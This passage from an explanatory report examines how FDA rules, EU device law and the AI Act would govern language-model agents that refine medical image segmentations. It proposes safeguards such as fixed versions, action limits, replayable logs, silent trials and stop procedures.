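The third case is difficult because the manufacturer cannot describe a model that does not yet exist. It could describe the tests that any replacement must pass, but FDA might not consider that specific enough. An open-weight model would at least prevent unannounced changes, because the manufacturer could keep its own copy. A supplier might also offer a fixed version of a hosted model, but the manufacturer would need a replacement when the supplier retired it.

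If agents automatically retrain a model in a regulated product, each significant retraining would have to follow an authorised plan or go through a new submission. Yi and colleagues describe ReclAIm, a system of agents that monitors medical image classifiers and retrains them when their performance declines. It detected declines of up to 40.6% in 8 of 18 models and restored performance to within 2% of the original level.

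The FDA is willing to consider plans that include automatic changes and suggests setting limits on those changes. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the agency had authorised change plans through all three routes to market but had not authorised any adaptive AI device.

### FDA's draft lifecycle guidance and its advisers

A change plan covers only part of a device's life. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) proposes broader recommendations on design, risk management, testing, maintenance and the documents a manufacturer should submit. Its appendices cover usability testing and include an example model card, a short summary of a model for users. Usability testing would be a good way to check whether reviewers notice a wrong mask.

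The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, marked "Not for implementation". FDA has placed the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda. Manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate what FDA may ask for, but it adds no new requirements.

FDA has also sought advice on devices that use generative AI, the topic of its Digital Health Advisory Committee's first meeting, in November 2024. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to create synthetic content, such as text and images. The language model in a refinement agent fits this definition, even if the segmentation tool does not.

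The committee discussed testing before release, risk management, and monitoring after release. Craven (2024) reported in *Generative AI*, a trade report on the first day, that participants sometimes disagreed. Craven also reported that on the second day the committee's chair, Amy Bhatt, described the meeting as an opportunity to think about the infrastructure and guardrails for monitoring.

The law firm Jones Day concluded in *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024) that generative devices might need additional regulatory controls. Public Citizen, a campaign group, published testimony calling for stricter oversight. The Digital Health Advisory Committee's advice does not bind FDA or manufacturers.

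### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. Software intended for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment is a medical device. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that contours tumours for radiotherapy could therefore be in class IIb or III. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence.

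The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI. As adopted, it treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body. Several of its articles address problems that arise with refinement agents:

- *Article 12* requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life.
- *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias.
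- *Article 25* requires the manufacturer and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the manufacturer needs. This could cover a rented language model.
- *Article 26* requires users such as hospitals to assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months and suspend use if they identify a serious risk.

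Like the FDA's change plans, Article 43 of the EU AI Act allows for changes planned in advance. Changes that the manufacturer specified at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not trigger a new assessment under the Act.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's proposal assigned the earlier date to uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as recruitment, and the later date to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

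The duties for medical devices could still change, because in December 2025 the Commission separately proposed moving these devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply directly. Manufacturers therefore need to check the amended law before relying on the 2028 date or the articles above. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

### Whether any refinement agent has authorisation

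No refinement agent driven by a language model is known to have been authorised in the United States or the EU, but a definite answer would require checking the regulators' device records product by product.

The closest published count covers foundation models, the broader group that includes large language models. Yi and colleagues cite a review that found only one FDA-cleared product based on such a model as of 2025, Aidoc's CARE1. By then, the FDA had cleared more than 530 radiology algorithms, about 76% of all the AI devices it had cleared.

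The clinical evidence for agents is also limited. One review that Yi and colleagues cite found 20 studies of AI agents in clinical medicine, none of which was a prospective multicentre trial. Another found nine studies of agents in neuroradiology, and none included a safety assessment.

### Turning known failures into requirements

A regulator or hospital could require a specific safeguard for each failure that researchers have already observed. Some have a basis in current law, while others are still proposals:

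| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Defined intended use | The tool returns a mask for a structure that is absent | US and EU device law both depend on intended use |
| Fixed versions of the model, tool and prompt | A new model or wording changes accuracy or confidence | The law controls significant changes; fixing every version is a proposal |
| Limits on actions and rounds | Further corrections spoil a good mask | A proposal, with no specific legal limit |
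| Replayable log | The written explanation hides a wrong operation | The AI Act requires logs from its future start date; full replay is a proposal |
| Local validation | An error limit fails on scans from another site | Manufacturers must provide evidence; a separate test at every hospital is mostly a proposal |
| Silent trial | Developers have tested only on stored images | A proposal |
| Monitoring after release | A new scanner or model increases errors | EU law requires manufacturers to monitor devices; US law requires reports of certain harms and malfunctions |
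| Route for stopping use | One fault affects patient after patient | Device law provides for corrective action; advance triggers at each hospital are a proposal |

A useful statement of intended use would name the structures, types of scan, patients and users. For example, it might cover outlining the liver and kidneys on adult abdominal CT for a radiologist to review. The software should then block a request to outline a pancreatic tumour, because an instruction in the prompt might not stop the language model from attempting it.

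Software can limit the agent's actions in the same way. Fan and colleagues list limits on actions among the requirements that agents add to medical AI. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* describes MedOpenClaw, which restricts the agent to three groups of actions: controlling the image viewer, saving evidence and running approved analysis tools. MedOpenClaw enforces these limits from outside the viewer, so its developers did not have to change the viewer's source code.

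When the agent reaches its limit on rounds, the system could send a doctor the masks from every round, so the doctor can recover a good one that a later correction spoiled.

### What a replayable log can show

An investigator can use MedOpenClaw's log to reconstruct which views the agent opened and what evidence it had when it answered. A clinical log would also have to include the user's exact request, the version of every component, each intermediate mask, and any edits by the reviewer.

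Replaying the log repeats the recorded software operations but may not reproduce the language model's decisions. The model may produce different output on a second run, or its supplier may have retired that version. To test whether a fault recurs, investigators need access to the original model as well as the log.

MedOpenClaw also presents MedCopilot, an interface that shows clinicians the agent's actions and evidence. The paper describes it as a demonstration and does not claim that it has worked in clinical practice or saved time. It is not yet known whether clinicians would catch more errors with such a record.

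### Local validation, silent trials and monitoring

Before using an agent, a hospital could test the exact version it plans to install on its own stored scans. It could then run a silent trial, in which the agent processes new patients' scans but clinicians do not see its masks. Experts would later compare those masks with independently drawn ones. The trial would test the agent on the hospital's current scanners and mix of patients without affecting anyone's care.

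A silent trial cannot measure how the agent influences doctors, because they never see its output. A hospital whose agent passes the trial would still need a period of closely supervised clinical use, with the checks for automation bias that reader studies suggest.

Testing for a 1% failure rate requires 299 cases, which would take an expert about 150 hours if each reference mask takes 30 minutes to draw. Repeating this work for four model updates a year would take about 600 hours.

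Monitoring after release is cheaper per month but slow to detect a problem. Suppose a hospital audits 50 random masks a month and investigates when at least four have serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is 2%, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of months. If an update triples that rate to 6%, the audit triggers an investigation in only 35% of months, so detection takes nearly three months on average. A hospital therefore should not rely on monthly audits to catch an unannounced model change.

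The hospital also needs to decide in advance when to stop using the agent. Triggers could include a mask of the wrong organ reaching a treatment plan, an unapproved model version, or too many errors in an audit. A named person should have authority to switch the agent off, and staff should be able to return to manual contouring or an older tool. Staff could use a log of versions to find earlier patients whose masks came from the same faulty configuration and recheck them.

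### Who is responsible for harm

Regulators place most requirements on the manufacturer that sells the finished device. The manufacturer must control its suppliers and investigate faults, even if another company made the language model. Hospitals in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to.

A patient's claim for compensation could involve the clinician who approved the mask, the hospital that chose the agent or the manufacturer, depending on the facts and local law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Even under the directive, it remains difficult to show which component caused the harm, which is another reason to keep a detailed log.

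A hospital that assembles its own agent may take on responsibilities that usually belong to a manufacturer. EU device law allows in-house devices under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market can meet the patients' needs at an appropriate level. These conditions would apply even to an agent that might take little effort to build, such as a general model given a prompt and connected to MedSAM2.

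### Objections on cost and delay

Strict requirements could keep useful software from patients. Yi and colleagues note that imaging volumes are rising while staffing is not. They also cite a review of 38 studies in which AI that reordered radiologists' reading lists cut the time to a report by 43.7%. Reordering lists is a narrower use of AI than refining segmentations, but the result shows that delaying imaging software can leave patients worse off.

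Fixing versions means a hospital may have to keep using a weaker model while a better one is available. Small hospitals would also struggle to spend 150 expert hours on a validation test. If every site had to repeat the full test, only large centres might be able to use the agent.

Hospitals could reduce this burden by sharing a larger validation study and each testing a smaller local sample to check whether differences in scanners or patients affect accuracy. The small sample would not detect rare failures, but it could reveal a large drop in accuracy. A change plan could spare the manufacturer a new submission for each update, if the plan requires testing the complete agent every time.

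The requirements could also vary with the risk. An agent that estimates kidney volume for a research database needs less testing than one that outlines tumours for radiotherapy. Restricting actions, recording versions and logging masks should cost little compared with expert review, so cost is a weak reason to omit them. There is more reason to relax requirements for long silent trials and repeated local studies, especially when a clinician will draw the critical boundary independently.
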